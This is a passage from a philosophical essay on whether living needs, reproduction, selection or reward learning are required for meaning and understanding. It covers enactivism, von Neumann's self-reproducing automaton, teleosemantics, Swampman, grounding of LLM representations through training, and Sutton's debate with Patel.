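Varela later complained that people were stretching the term "autopoiesis" to cover social institutions. He proposed organisational closure as a broader notion that could apply to a nervous system or an immune system, whose processes depend on one another without producing a membrane. Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022), in *The Problem of Meaning*, describe the requirement as a network in which every process enables at least one other and is enabled by at least one other. They add that the network must be precarious, meaning that its processes would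 break down without this mutual support. A bacterium would soon die if its chemistry stopped, unless it was frozen, whereas an office building would remain standing if everyone in it stopped working.

Varela and the biologist Andreas Weber argued in 2002 that a system of this kind has a purpose of its own. Its parts and the whole exist for each other's sake, so nobody outside has to supply the purpose.

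### Why bare survival is not enough

Di Paolo saw a gap in this argument. At any moment a system either produces itself or doesn't, so a bacterium in rich sugar and one an hour from starving are equally autopoietic. If staying autopoietic were the only standard, nothing could be better, worse or dangerous for a bacterium. Every event it survived would be equally good for it, and an event that killed it would leave no bacterium for the event to be bad for.

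*Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency* (Di Paolo, 2005) identifies adaptivity as the missing ingredient. Di Paolo starts from a system's viability set, the range of conditions it can survive. Let *d* be the distance between the system's present state and the nearest edge of that range. A merely robust cell can tolerate a fall in *d* for a while, as a person can go a day without food. An adaptive cell also detects when *d* is small and falling, and acts to slow or reverse the fall before *d* reaches zero. Di Paolo's definition requires this only "in some circumstances", so an adaptive system can sometimes fail.

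Roughly speaking, a bacterium swims straight ahead while the sugar around it is increasing. When the sugar starts to decrease, it tumbles and sets off in a new direction, and it repeats this until the level rises again. It does so long before it starves. So for the bacterium, more sugar is better than less, and a falling level is a bad sign even though nothing has yet gone wrong.

Barandiaran and Moreno argue that adaptivity requires a regulatory subsystem that is part of the organism but can work partly independently of its basic metabolism. The bacterium's receptors and swimming apparatus are a plausible example, since they help to find sugar but don't digest it. Because of this partial independence, a bacterium might swim towards a useless chemical that happened to fit its sugar receptors.

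### Two requirements for artificial agents

Froese and Ziemke turned the theory into two principles for building artificial agents. An agent must generate its own identity, at some level of description, as a cell does by producing itself. It must also be able to regulate how it interacts with its surroundings in relation to some limit on its viability. They think both are necessary for an agent to have a meaningful perspective, but they don't say they are enough together.

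Designers usually give a robot needs by programming them in. Froese and Ziemke discuss a robot designed by the psychologist Domenico Parisi, with one input standing for hunger and another for thirst. These inputs affect what the robot does, but Froese and Ziemke argue that it wants a drink only in a metaphorical sense, because an observer gives the inputs their meaning. They also imagine a robot that has to keep moving on a table without falling off. Its designer could add a rule that it must also stay on the left half. The robot would then "fail" whenever it crossed the middle, but crossing would make no difference to the robot itself.

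The table example works well for the arbitrary rule but less well for the edge. A robot that drops onto a stone floor may break, whatever its designer intended. Some limits on a machine are therefore real, even if the machine did not produce its own body.

The requirement of self-production is so hard to meet that Froese and Ziemke call it the hard problem of enactive AI. It seems to rule out designing the agent directly. It also rules out simply evolving one on a computer, because the experimenter has to specify in advance which individuals the program will compare. Froese and Ziemke suggest that engineers should instead design conditions in which an agent might form by itself, much as a chemist might set up conditions for droplets to form.

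Kiverstein and colleagues reported in 2022 that physically self-producing agents had proved difficult to design. They take up Di Paolo's suggestion that a pattern of movement could sustain itself instead, such as a habit that strengthens when carried out and fades when neglected. On this view, such a habit could have needs, as a metabolism does, and so make some events good for it and others bad. If so, an agent could meet the requirement without any living chemistry. This makes the theory far more open to machines than Jonas's talk of metabolism suggests, but it also makes the stakes smaller, since losing a habit such as whistling is a much lesser harm than starving.

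Kiverstein and colleagues also describe a simulated agent that learned to move up a chemical gradient as a bacterium does. The simulation may be a good model of how a bacterium steers, but the agent had no metabolism for the chemical to feed, so by Jonas's standard nothing was at stake for it. Enactivists disagree about whether a computer model of a self-producing system could itself be self-producing. Their dispute resembles the one between Searle and his critics over whether running the right program is enough for understanding.

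### Soft robots

In 2019, the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio made the more practical proposal of building soft, vulnerable robots that regulate their own condition. Such a robot could itself be harmed, and regulating its condition would include avoiding that harm.

Such a robot comes close to being adaptive if it pulls its hand off a hotplate before the skin melts, because it acts on a dangerous trend before reaching the limit. It doesn't produce itself, since a factory made the skin and the robot can't grow more. Whether that disqualifies it depends on why self-production is supposed to matter. If the point is that damage should be real, the robot qualifies, because its skin melts at a certain temperature whatever anyone has decided. If the point is that the agent's goals should not come from a designer, it qualifies only in part, because somebody chose to make it protect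 its skin and could have made it indifferent to burns.

A critic might reply that people didn't choose their aversion to burns either. Enactivists have to answer that human aversions belong to a process that keeps the person in existence, and that the person would no longer exist if the process stopped. This is a real difference from the robot, which could be stored indefinitely with its burnt hand. But the difference is one of degree in at least some respects, and it would be smaller for a robot that could repair its own skin.

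### What the theory implies about LLMs

An LLM is much less like a bacterium than a soft robot is. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) describes LLMs as "allopoietic", meaning that they produce something other than themselves. They produce answers for their users, while a bacterium produces more of itself. Heylighen also calls LLMs "allotelic", meaning that any goals they form are subordinate to goals that somebody else has given them.

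A data centre, like an organism, needs a constant flow of energy and has to get rid of heat. But people and equipment maintain that flow, and Heylighen says it plays no role in the model's decisions. If the power failed, the model would stop. It has no process for sustaining itself that a prompt could help or harm. Heylighen therefore distinguishes acquired preferences, which LLMs have, from inherent values, which he traces to natural selection and the need for self-maintenance. He also concludes that LLMs don't feel anything, because he takes a feeling to be an experience of something as good or bad for one's own life.

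As a description of how people ordinarily use LLMs, most of this is right. It is less clear that it must stay right. An LLM with access to a bank account could pay the electricity bill for the computers it runs on, if someone gave it that job. Heylighen would presumably say that the goal still came from a person. But the claim that energy plays no role in its decisions would then be false, and the argument would rest entirely on where the goal came from. (Researchers have tried giving agents budgets of this kind, and what those agents do is a separate question.)

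Heylighen also concedes that LLMs absorb human values from their training text, and that this lets them concentrate on what is relevant. This causes trouble for other enactivists. Kiverstein and colleagues had given the problem of relevance as a main reason for wanting agents with needs of their own. Almost anything a system knows might bear on its situation, and it can't check everything. They argued that an organism doesn't face this problem in the same way, because its needs already make some things stand out. Yet an LLM asked about a strange mushroom will usually discuss whether it is poisonous and leave out less relevant facts about mushrooms. If Heylighen is right, a system with no stakes of its own can learn to pick out what matters from text written by people who have them.

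So the practical argument for stakes is weaker than it looked before LLMs. Enactivists can still argue that a second-hand sense of relevance might fail in situations unlike any in the training text, which would be worth testing. Or they can argue that identifying what matters to people is different from having something matter to you. That seems true, but it means they can no longer use performance as evidence.

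Not all enactivists think conversation with an LLM is meaningless. *Incorporating Machine-Others* (2026) argues that LLMs lack true linguistic agency and so cannot join in making sense of things as another person would, but that some shared sense-making still takes place. The human has to do more of the work to keep the conversation going, and the paper suggests that reading a novel may be similar. This view fits the ordinary experience of finding an LLM's answers meaningful, without implying that they are meaningful to the LLM.

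### Is a candle flame trying to stay alight?

Villalobos and Ward doubt that the theory establishes purpose even in bacteria. They point out that a candle flame, like a bacterium, depends on some things around it and not on others. Oxygen keeps the flame burning, while nitrogen and argon make no difference, yet nobody infers that the flame seeks or values oxygen. Similarly, hot water extracts substances from tea leaves but not from the bag, without seeking them.

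Enactivists can say that a bacterium differs from hot water because its activity forms a closed loop, in which sensing and movement depend on each other. Villalobos and Ward reply that a purpose has to be directed at something, and a closed loop isn't. They argue that, as far as the loop itself goes, the surroundings are just another part of it, and an observer decides to describe the bacterium as aiming at sugar. They cite Maturana, who helped invent the theory of autopoiesis but never accepted that living things have purposes. He held that a living system has no inside or outside as far as its own closed operation goes.

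The best reply to the candle example appeals to adaptivity, which Villalobos and Ward expressly leave aside. A bacterium changes course when its food is running out, whereas a flame does nothing different when the wax is running low. Kiverstein and colleagues say that this makes the relation between an organism and its surroundings asymmetrical, because the organism adjusts its exchanges with them according to how well it is doing.

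Adaptivity alone isn't enough either, on the enactivists' own account, because a robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger would have it. They need both precariousness and adaptivity. The bacterium has both, whereas the flame has to keep going to exist but doesn't regulate itself, and the vacuum cleaner regulates its charge but still exists when switched off. Villalobos and Ward reasonably ask why closure and selective dependence would together give a system a purpose if neither does so alone. Enactivists need to answer the same question about precariousness and adaptivity.

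Perhaps regulation gives the activity a direction, while precariousness determines what benefits from it. When the bacterium turns towards sugar, it benefits from its own movement, and it would not exist without such movements. This gives us a reason to speak of success and failure without referring to a designer. But it doesn't yet show that the bacterium has a point of view, since oil is also good for an engine and we don't suppose that the engine minds when it runs low.

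Froese and Ziemke admit that the step from precarious life to a meaningful perspective is not logically necessary. They ask readers to judge it by how coherent the whole theory is. Part of their case comes from the biologist Jakob von Uexküll, who began with human experience. We know from our own lives that the world can matter to a living thing, and we see other animals as acting for reasons too, so it is reasonable to think that the world matters to them. This argument is much more persuasive for a dog that whines at its empty bowl than for a bacterium, which few people see as a subject before they accept a theory that says it is one. Froese (2007), in *On the Role of AI in the Ongoing Paradigm Shift*, had already conceded that argument alone would not convince anyone who started from the opposite assumptions about the mind.

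### Needs without words, and words on life support

Bacteria have had needs for billions of years but have never understood a sentence, which is strange if needs give rise to understanding. An LLM, by contrast, can explain step by step how a bacterium digests sugar.

Enactivists reply that they never said needs were enough for language. Froese and Ziemke expected to add further requirements as the theory came to cover emotion and social life. Thompson describes a series of steps from life to mind, with language coming much later than the first steps, in which a living thing's adaptive activity makes its surroundings meaningful to it and so is a simple form of cognition. This reply is consistent, but the theory then explains little about language. To show that a speaker must have needs, enactivists would have to show that the later steps can't occur without the earlier ones. The fact that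 the later steps have always followed the earlier ones in the history of life on Earth is only weak evidence of this, just as birds' use of feathers was weak evidence that aeroplanes would need them.

A patient in intensive care poses the opposite difficulty. She relies on a ventilator, a feeding tube and a dialysis machine and does almost nothing to keep herself alive, yet she understands what the doctors say. If understanding depended on acting to keep oneself alive, hers should be fading.

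An enactivist would naturally answer that machines have taken over only a few of her body's jobs. Her cells still metabolise, her wounds heal, her hormones and temperature adjust, and she would die if all that stopped. Her life is as precarious as anyone's, and probably more so. Diego Cosmelli and Thompson argued similarly in 2011 that to keep the philosopher's brain in a vat working normally, the vat would have to be a surrogate body that regulated its own internal processes and responded to the brain. Nasuto and Bishop quote this with approval.

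That answer deals with ordinary life support, but it is hard to reconcile with what Nasuto and Bishop say about a robot that Nasuto helped to build at the University of Reading. The team took nerve cells from the brains of foetal rats and grew them on a plate with 64 electrodes. Tens of thousands of cells connected with one another. Signals from the robot's ultrasonic sensors stimulated the cells, and a computer turned their activity into commands for the wheels, so the robot could avoid obstacles. The cells were alive and precarious, and depended on technicians for nutrients and antibiotics.

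Nasuto and Bishop deny that this robot has any real understanding, partly because its embodiment is too poor. Most people would agree, but the patient also gets her nutrients and antibiotics from others. The relevant difference can't simply be that her cells are alive or that she looks after herself. It might be that her brain still belongs to a body that regulates itself as a whole, or that she has a complete human brain and decades of experience. Defenders of purely functional accounts would expect her to understand for the second reason, which has nothing to do with upkeep. The comparison doesn't show which explanation is right.

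### From mattering to meaning

Kiverstein and colleagues say they will use "meaning" and "relevance" interchangeably. They distinguish both from information, which they take to be only a correlation between two things. Sugar is relevant to a bacterium, so in their usage it is meaningful to the bacterium. But the dispute about purely symbolic models was about whether words and thoughts are about anything. A thing can be relevant to a creature that has no thoughts about it, as vitamin C was to sailors for centuries before anyone had the idea of a vitamin.

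People also understand things that have no bearing on their survival. An astronomer knows what "the moons of Jupiter" means, although she would live just as long if there were none. A hunger striker understands the word "food" while acting against his own metabolism. Enactivists can reply that the astronomer cares about her subject and the hunger striker about his cause. Kiverstein and colleagues say that human concerns go far beyond biological need, and that many come from social and cultural life. This is plausible, but the concerns that supposedly give these words meaning are then only distantly connected to staying alive, which raises the question of whether the meaning still depends on having a body that must feed itself.

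Another example from Nasuto and Bishop suggests that having needs doesn't make a creature's symbols meaningful to it. In experiments they describe, researchers trained rats to turn left or right on command by stimulating the parts of the brain that receive signals from the whiskers, and rewarded correct turns by stimulating a pleasure pathway. The rats still refused to do things that seemed dangerous to them. Other researchers made the brain cells of mice sensitive to light and used pulses of light as rewards. Nasuto and Bishop then imagine a healthy mouse trained with such rewards to shuffle Chinese symbols according to rules, so that it could be part of a Chinese room. The mouse would have hunger, fear and a complete living body, but they argue that it still wouldn't really understand the symbols, because the rules come from outside and are arbitrary as far as its own biology is concerned.

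This verdict is sensible, and it narrows the theory considerably. A system's needs must connect with its symbols in the right way, just as Fodor said that symbols must connect with the world in the right way. Enactivists need to explain that connection for words like "poisonous", and explaining it for words like "Jupiter" will be much harder.

Some of them would reject the demand. Thompson thinks of a living thing's relation to its world as a kind of directedness, without any inner content that could match or fail to match the facts. Froese and Ziemke trace the "aboutness" of thought to the significance that an organism's precarious activity creates, rather than to inner representations. If so, they have a theory of why things matter to living creatures, which doesn't compete directly with Harnad's theory of how "zebra" comes to refer to zebras.

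But it is hard to do without the idea of a mistake. A bacterium that swims towards a useless chemical because the chemical fits its sugar receptors seems to have mistaken it for food. The bacterium's needs explain why sugar would have been better for it, but not why the state of its receptors counts as a sign of sugar, when anything that fits them produces the same state. The explanation might lie in what the receptors did for the bacterium's ancestors.

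## The view that meaning begins with reproduction and selection

A bacterium has sugar receptors because similar receptors led its ancestors to sugar. Bacteria that swam towards food divided more often than those that didn't, and passed on their receptors. This history gives us a reason to call the receptor's state a sign of sugar, and to call it a mistake when a useless chemical sets the receptor off. Reproduction matters to the debate about understanding because natural selection can work only on things that make copies of themselves, and on this view selection is what allows a state to be right or wrong about something.

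The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could build a copy of itself. His design needed a set of symbols that the machine both uses as instructions and copies. Some theorists see this as the simplest case of symbols having meaning for the system that contains them.

### Von Neumann's automaton

In his 1948 lecture *General and Logical Theory of Automata*, von Neumann imagined many simple machine parts, of about a dozen kinds, floating in a reservoir. He asked whether someone could assemble these into a machine that would then build others exactly like itself. One might expect not, since a machine usually seems more complicated than what it makes.

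His design has a constructor A, a copier B and a controller C. The constructor reads a description of any machine and builds that machine from the floating parts. The copier duplicates any description, whatever it describes. When somebody inserts a description, the controller does three things:

1. It makes A build the machine that the description specifies.
2. It makes B copy the description.
3. It puts the copy into the new machine and sets the machine loose.

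Together, the three components form a machine, D. If D receives a description of another machine, it builds that machine. When the description is of D itself, D builds a second D and gives it a copy of the description, so the result is identical to the original D and its description.

The copier prevents a regress. If the description had to cover the whole machine, itself included, it would have to contain a description of itself, which would contain another, and so on. In von Neumann's design, the description covers only D. The machine interprets it once, as instructions, and copies it once without interpreting it. *From Idea to Reality* identifies this double use as the fundamental feature of the design. Von Neumann compared the description to a gene, five years before anyone knew the structure of DNA, though he thought a real gene probably contains only general cues.

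According to *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, von Neumann was looking for what a machine needs in order to evolve. He could have achieved mere copying much more simply, since a growing crystal repeats its own pattern. Suppose the description covers D and an extra device F, so that the machine builds F as a by-product each time it reproduces. A random change in the part about D will usually stop the machine from reproducing. A change in the part about F produces a different device, but the machine still reproduces and passes the change on. Von Neumann concluded that machines below some level of complexity can make only things simpler than themselves, while machines above it can make things equally complex or even more so.

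The copier handles the description by shape alone, as Searle handles Chinese characters. The constructor does what the description specifies, so the marks are more than shapes for the machine as a whole. But the constructor also follows rules, as a loom does when it weaves a pattern from punched cards, and the loom does not understand the pattern.

### Semantic closure

Howard Pattee, a physicist who turned to theoretical biology, asked what makes a molecule a description of anything. His answer is that the description specifies the machinery that reads it. *Evolving Self-reference* (Pattee, 2012) calls this semantic closure.

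In a cell, the three letters GCU stand for the amino acid alanine because certain enzymes attach alanine to the small molecules that recognise GCU. With different enzymes, the same letters could stand for something else. The cell's own DNA specifies the enzymes that give it meaning, and both last only if the cell survives and divides. No biologist has to interpret the DNA for it to have this meaning. *Life and Reference* quotes Pattee's view that natural selection is "necessary to generate function or meaning" in DNA.

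Software can meet the first half of this condition. Programmers often write a compiler, a program that turns source code into a working program, in the language it translates. Given its own source code, such a compiler produces a new copy of itself, and an ordinary file command can duplicate the source. The source code therefore specifies its own reader, but hardly anyone would say that the compiler understands programming.

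The second half of Pattee's requirement, about survival, does exclude the compiler, which lasts only because programmers find it useful. Rocha (2001), in *Evolution with Material Symbol Systems*, adds a requirement about matter. He concludes that open-ended evolution needs symbols, and that the bodies they specify must come from materials that organise themselves. DNA specifies the order of the amino acids in a protein, for example, but the protein folds mostly through physical forces. Others are more hopeful about computation. *Closing the Loop* (2024) models the evolution of semantic closure in steps, from simple reaction networks to chemical systems that build themselves and anticipate change.

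One of Harnad's complaints was that the words in a book mean something only because readers supply the meaning. Semantic closure answers this complaint, because a cell contains its own reader. But the cell reads instructions for making a cell. A damaged gene may produce a useless enzyme, but that isn't a false statement. The word "poisonous" has to be about something outside the system, such as mushrooms, and semantic closure by itself doesn't provide that connection.

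### What the frog's signal means

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that, according to teleosemantics, what a mental state is about depends at least partly on biological functions. Most defenders take a thing's function to be whatever selection favoured it for. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but they exist today because of the pumping, so only pumping is their function.

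The standard example is a frog. Certain cells in its eye, which Maturana and three other scientists described in 1959, respond to small, dark, moving things, and the frog then shoots out its tongue. The frog will also snap at a lead pellet rolled past it. If the cells' signal meant whatever causes it, it would mean "fly or pellet", and the frog could never be wrong. But frogs still have this signal because their ancestors got flies by responding to it. So the signal means that there is a fly, and it is false when the thing is a pellet.

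The philosopher Fred Dretske started from natural signs, such as smoke, which indicates fire but can't be mistaken about it. A state inside an animal can be mistaken once it has acquired the function of indicating something. Dretske thought learning could give a state that function within one lifetime, when the brain comes to use the state to control some movement because of what the state indicates.

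Millikan instead explains a signal's meaning by looking at whoever uses it. In *Teleosemantics*, the philosopher David Papineau illustrates her approach with monkeys that run up trees when they hear a leopard alarm, look up at an eagle alarm and look down at a snake alarm. The leopard call means "leopard" because running up a tree helps the listeners survive when there is a leopard. If a monkey gives that call at a bush, the call is false, even if the caller can't tell the bush from a leopard.

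These approaches can give different answers about the frog. Its stomach needs food, so Millikan's approach suggests that the signal means "frog food". An approach based on what the cells can detect suggests something more like "small dark moving thing". In the ponds where frogs evolved, nearly all small dark moving things were food, so the history of selection fits both answers. Fodor thought this a serious defect, because people can easily think of something as small and dark without thinking of it as food.

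This ambiguity seems harmless for frogs. Nothing a frog does depends on the difference between a fly and a small dark thing, so there may be no fact about which one its signal means. But a person can refuse a small dark thing because it is a raisin and she hates raisins. Finer meanings plausibly need a wider range of behaviour, as Harnad argued about machines.

### Tasting instead of dying

Natural selection is wasteful because a creature that eats the wrong berry dies without learning anything. Heylighen takes up the psychologist Donald Campbell's idea that organisms evolve "vicarious selectors", internal mechanisms that reject bad actions before those actions can kill. A bitter taste, for example, takes the place of death by poison because it makes the animal spit out the berry.

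Vicarious selectors can fail, as when poisonous fruit tastes sweet. Evolution has therefore added more of them, in layers. Pain makes an animal pull away from thorns before they injure it badly, and an animal that can imagine the pain will avoid the bush. Each layer lets the animal discover a mistake earlier and with less harm.

This explains how a creature can respond to a danger that neither it nor its parents have met. It also weakens the link between meaning and reproduction. If a taste can stand in for death, perhaps a warning from another person, for example, can stand in for the taste. Heylighen denies that LLMs have values of their own, but he regards reinforcement learning as vicarious selection, in artificial networks as well as brains, because successful responses become more frequent and unsuccessful ones fade.

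### Who has to reproduce

Childless people understand as much as anyone else, so if understanding requires reproduction, the requirement can only concern the history of a lineage. Even this requirement needs careful wording, because mules are almost always sterile and so form no lineage, yet they find water as well as horses do.

A mule inherits its eyes from long lines of horses and donkeys. The relevant history must therefore be the history of the mechanism, regardless of which kind of animal has it.

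Enactivists who follow Maturana and Varela leave reproduction out of the definition of a living thing, because a cell must already be producing itself before it can divide. The disagreement is clearest in the hypothetical case of a first cell that had no ancestors and could steer towards sugar by luck. An enactivist who accepts adaptivity would say that sugar was already good for the cell and that it was already making sense of its surroundings. A strict teleosemanticist would have to say that its receptors had no function, and so meant nothing, until selection had favoured some of its descendants for having them.

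The enactivist seems to be right that sugar was good for the first cell. It is harder to say whether the receptor was already a sign of sugar because, as with the frog, nothing in the cell's present state determines what the receptor is supposed to respond to.

Learned skills such as reading create a different difficulty. Writing is about 5,000 years old, too recent for evolution to have produced a part of the brain for reading. A person recognises the word "poison" on a bottle because of lessons at school. Teleosemanticists deal with this by allowing learning to create functions, as Dretske did. But then a system with no ancestors might acquire meaningful states by learning.

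Some would reply that learning counts only because evolution produced the capacity to learn. A forum post, *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, shows how little this would exclude. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights to reduce its error, optimised the LLM, people optimised gradient descent, and evolution optimised people. If meaning requires a chain leading back to natural selection, LLMs have one. (The post itself sees no need to make this a requirement.)

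### Swampman

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined a creature with no history. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson is standing nearby. It destroys him and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, which he called Swampman, goes to Davidson's house, seems to recognise his friends and begins writing philosophy articles. Davidson held that Swampman doesn't recognise anybody, because he has never met anyone, and means nothing by the word "house", because he never learned it.

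Even more strangely, teleosemantics implies that none of Swampman's parts has a function, because none of them is there through selection. Even his heart isn't for pumping blood. If he saw a leopard, shouted "Leopard!" and climbed a tree, his shout would not be true. Most people find this hard to accept, especially since he would climb the tree as quickly as Davidson would.

Papineau has answered that teleosemantics is a theory of what meaning turns out to be, just as water turned out to be H₂O, so it doesn't have to fit purely imaginary cases such as Swampman. This is a fair defence of the theory as an account of animals, but it is less helpful for new kinds of machine, where the question is how far the account extends.

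The case does show that functional understanding doesn't depend on history. Swampman could pass a toxicology exam, and anyone who wanted to explain how would study his brain as it is now. Researchers who look inside LLMs often take the same approach, because they want to know what a component currently contributes to an answer. So teleosemantics may explain what a system's states refer to, but we can't use it to predict what the system can do.

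### Training as selection

If learning can create functions, training a neural network might do so too. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argued that it can, and that a model trained only on text may therefore refer to things in the world. The final version (2026) sets two conditions for such reference. A state inside the model must carry information about the thing, and a history of selection must have given the state the function of carrying that information.

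The condition about information is easier to meet. The text reflects the world its writers live in, so a model can get information about uranium second-hand, as most people do.

The 2023 version also includes a thought experiment in which millions of people have an implant from birth that records everything they see, hear and feel, and every movement they make. Engineers train a network on the recordings by having it predict the next few seconds. Its "words" would have rich links to sights, sounds and movements, yet it has only predicted the next part of a recording, much as an LLM predicts the next token. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that tying words to sensory data is different from tying them to the world. This conclusion challenges Harnad, whose early account of "horse" relied on images and their names.

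The condition about selection is harder to meet. Whether a prediction of the next token is right depends on what the text contains, not on how things are. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore rely mainly on later training. For example, judges might compare pairs of answers and choose whichever contains fewer falsehoods, and an algorithm would then adjust the model to make such answers more likely. Training preserves internal states that carry information about the subject because they help to produce true answers. When the model later gets a fact wrong, it misrepresents the world, as the frog does with the pellet.

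In a post for the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière add, more tentatively, that predicting text might sometimes be enough. A network trained only to predict moves in a board game can develop states that track the positions of the pieces, because tracking the pieces improves its predictions.

They also conclude that a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. If engineers connect a finished language model to a robot but never train it on whether the robot's actions succeed, the model's words refer to the same things as before. Vision-language-action models are different, because their training favours states that help the robot do something, such as lift a cup.

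The most serious objection is that training rewards a model for saying what the judges believe, even when it is false. If most of them believe that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, training will favour states that lead the model to say so. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* concludes that pretraining gives a model states that represent which words occur together, and that fine-tuning shifts those states towards representing what people believe. The frog's states were selected without judges, since a pellet fails to feed a frog whatever anyone believes.

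This is a good objection, but the same reasoning may give the wrong answer about children. A child learns "mushroom" partly from her parents' corrections, and we don't conclude that her word refers to what her parents believe. The comparison is not exact, because she also sees mushrooms. The objection is even weaker when training rewards something that nobody has to judge, such as whether a program written by an LLM runs or crashes. The argument from selection therefore works better for what models say about code than for what they say about the Great Wall.

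Williams (2025) raises a related difficulty. A model's internal states may match the structure of something in the world, as a map matches a city, but a match isn't enough for representation. The model must also use that match in a way that explains its success at a task, and a system confined to text doesn't seem to be engaged in the right sort of task. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, disagrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière more fundamentally. Cojocariu argues that organisms achieve grounding by encountering a world that matters to them, and that language coordinates with this connection but doesn't create it.

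Whether training counts as selection is also debatable. Evolution produces many variants, most of which die out, whereas gradient descent keeps a single network and calculates a small change to each weight. Reinforcement learning is somewhat closer to selection, since the model produces several answers and training makes the better ones more likely. This difference could decide the question if a function requires competing variants, but it matters little if a state only has to persist because of what it did.

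Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that the theory has odd results for machines as well as people. If two networks had identical weights, one through training and the other through random chance, they would give the same answer to every question. But according to the theory, only the trained network's word "Paris" would refer to Paris. The other network would begin to acquire functions of its own after a little training.

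Wojciech Kryszak, commenting on the blog post, pointed out that engineers also tune an industrial controller until its internal states guide it successfully. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept that this kind of reference is easy to achieve, since they think that cells in the visual part of the brain represent edges without understanding them. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) reasonably asks what grounding achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding. Grounding would at least mean that the model's words are about Paris whether or not readers interpret them that way.

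Words also reproduce. On Millikan's theory, speakers copy "poisonous" from one another, and the word persists because it helps listeners avoid dangerous things. When an LLM uses the word in the usual sort of context, it may be producing another copy with the usual meaning. But this wouldn't show that the LLM understands the word, since a label on a bottle also carries that meaning without understanding it.

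### What artificial reproduction has shown

In the 1950s the geneticist Lionel Penrose made pieces of plywood that hooked together in pairs when he shook them in a tray, but only if a hooked pair was already among them. The pair copied itself without anything resembling thought. Pesavento, in *von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine*, describes a working version of von Neumann's full design in a grid of simulated cells. The machine follows its tape as instructions and also copies it, but the tape describes only the machine.

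In 2021 Sam Kriegman, Douglas Blackiston and colleagues reported that small clusters of frog cells, called xenobots, could assemble copies of themselves. The clusters swim around and push loose cells into piles, and the larger piles develop into new swimming clusters. A computer search found that C-shaped clusters could keep reproducing for more generations than round ones. The clusters have no nerve cells, and they carry no description of the C shape that they could pass on to their copies.

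Philippe Wyder and colleagues (2025) built robots from motorised bars with magnets at their ends. A tetrahedron-shaped robot picked up a spare bar and used it like a walking stick, which made it about two-thirds faster going downhill. This is growth from the parts of other robots rather than reproduction.

Software experiments have gone further, because they can run through thousands of generations. In Thomas Ray's Tierra, from around 1990, a program of 80 instructions copied itself inside a computer's memory. The copying sometimes went wrong, and the system deleted old and faulty programs when space ran short. Programs of only 45 instructions soon appeared that couldn't copy themselves and used their neighbours' copying code instead. These parasites, which nobody had designed, found that code by searching for a short pattern of instructions. A teleosemanticist could say that the pattern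 has the function of locating the code. If this is meaning, it is minimal and concerns nothing outside the computer's memory.

Avida, a later system of the same type, allows a cleaner test. In 2003 Richard Lenski, Charles Ofria and colleagues gave its self-copying programs extra running time for performing logical operations on numbers. The hardest operation was to compare two binary numbers digit by digit and check whether they match. It evolved in 23 of 50 populations when the researchers also rewarded simpler operations, but in none of 50 when they rewarded only the hardest one. The programs copied themselves and mutated in both experiments, so the difference in results came from which operations the researchers rewarded.

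## The view that understanding needs reward and learning from experience

In Avida, populations of programs changed over many generations because the researchers rewarded some operations and not others. Reinforcement learning uses rewards to change a single learner during its lifetime. The learner acts, senses what follows and receives a number measuring how good the outcome was, and it gradually changes its behaviour to get higher numbers. Richard Sutton thinks this is how a mind comes to understand its world, and that a system trained to imitate people skips this essential step.

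Sutton put forward the reward hypothesis in 2004. Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis* describes it as the claim that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single number received over time. A reward in this sense need not feel like anything. Taha gives the example of an athlete who endures pain in training to reach a later goal, so something painful can still be rewarding. Similarly, we can't tell whether a program enjoys anything from the fact that it receives a reward of 1.

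### Predicting people and predicting events

Sutton applied these ideas to LLMs in September 2025, in an interview that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published as *Richard Sutton*. He first argues that an LLM has no goal, and that without one, "There's no right thing to say." For example, if someone asks an LLM whether a mushroom is safe to eat, the network has learned in pretraining what people tend to write after such a question, but Sutton argues that nothing in this training makes one answer better than another. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that brings the most reward, so a learner can try an action and find out whether it was right. An LLM gets no such feedback in ordinary conversation.

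Sutton also rejects the view, held by many researchers, that pretraining gives a system prior knowledge that later learning can build on. Prior knowledge is a first guess about the truth, and he thinks a system can't have one if its training never defines what the truth would be.

Sutton's second complaint is that LLMs model what people say, which is different from modeling what will happen. A child who expects a dropped cup to bounce learns something when it breaks. But Sutton says an LLM is never really surprised by a reply it would not have predicted, because the reply doesn't change its weights.

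He contrasts this with a learner that learns from a continuous stream of sensations, actions and rewards. Everything it knows is about that stream, such as which events tend to follow others, so it can check its knowledge against what happens next, without a teacher. Sutton divides such a learner into four parts. A policy chooses actions, a value function predicts future reward, a perception component works out the current situation, and a transition model predicts the consequences of actions. The value function lets a distant goal guide current behaviour. For example, when a chess player takes a piece, her predicted chance of winning goes up, and that increase reinforces the move long before the game ends. The transition model learns from everything the learner senses, of which reward is only a small part.

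### Patel's replies

Patel answered that an LLM does predict what will happen, since anyone can ask it what a user is likely to say next. Sutton replied that the model would answer but would not change if its prediction failed. Patel then pointed to training, in which the network predicts a token, the prediction is compared with the real token, and the network is adjusted. Sutton answered that the next token is an action because it is what the model should output, whereas a prediction would be about how the world responds.

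Each of them seems to be right about a different stage. During pretraining, the network predicts tokens that people have already written, so it is predicting something outside itself and correcting its mistakes. The model's tokens become its own actions only when people use the finished model, and by then this correction has stopped.

Patel also suggested that predicting the next token is a goal. Sutton denied this because predicting tokens doesn't influence them. But a weather forecaster doesn't influence the weather either, and her forecasts are still right or wrong. Sutton himself says that predictions about the world have a ground truth. The lack of influence may show that a pure text predictor has no goal, but not that nothing it learns can be true. A fairer objection is that pretraining checks the network against text, which may be mistaken about the world. Yet some text records what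 happened. To predict the last line of a lab notebook, a network has to predict how the experiment turned out. How much it can learn from such records is an empirical question.

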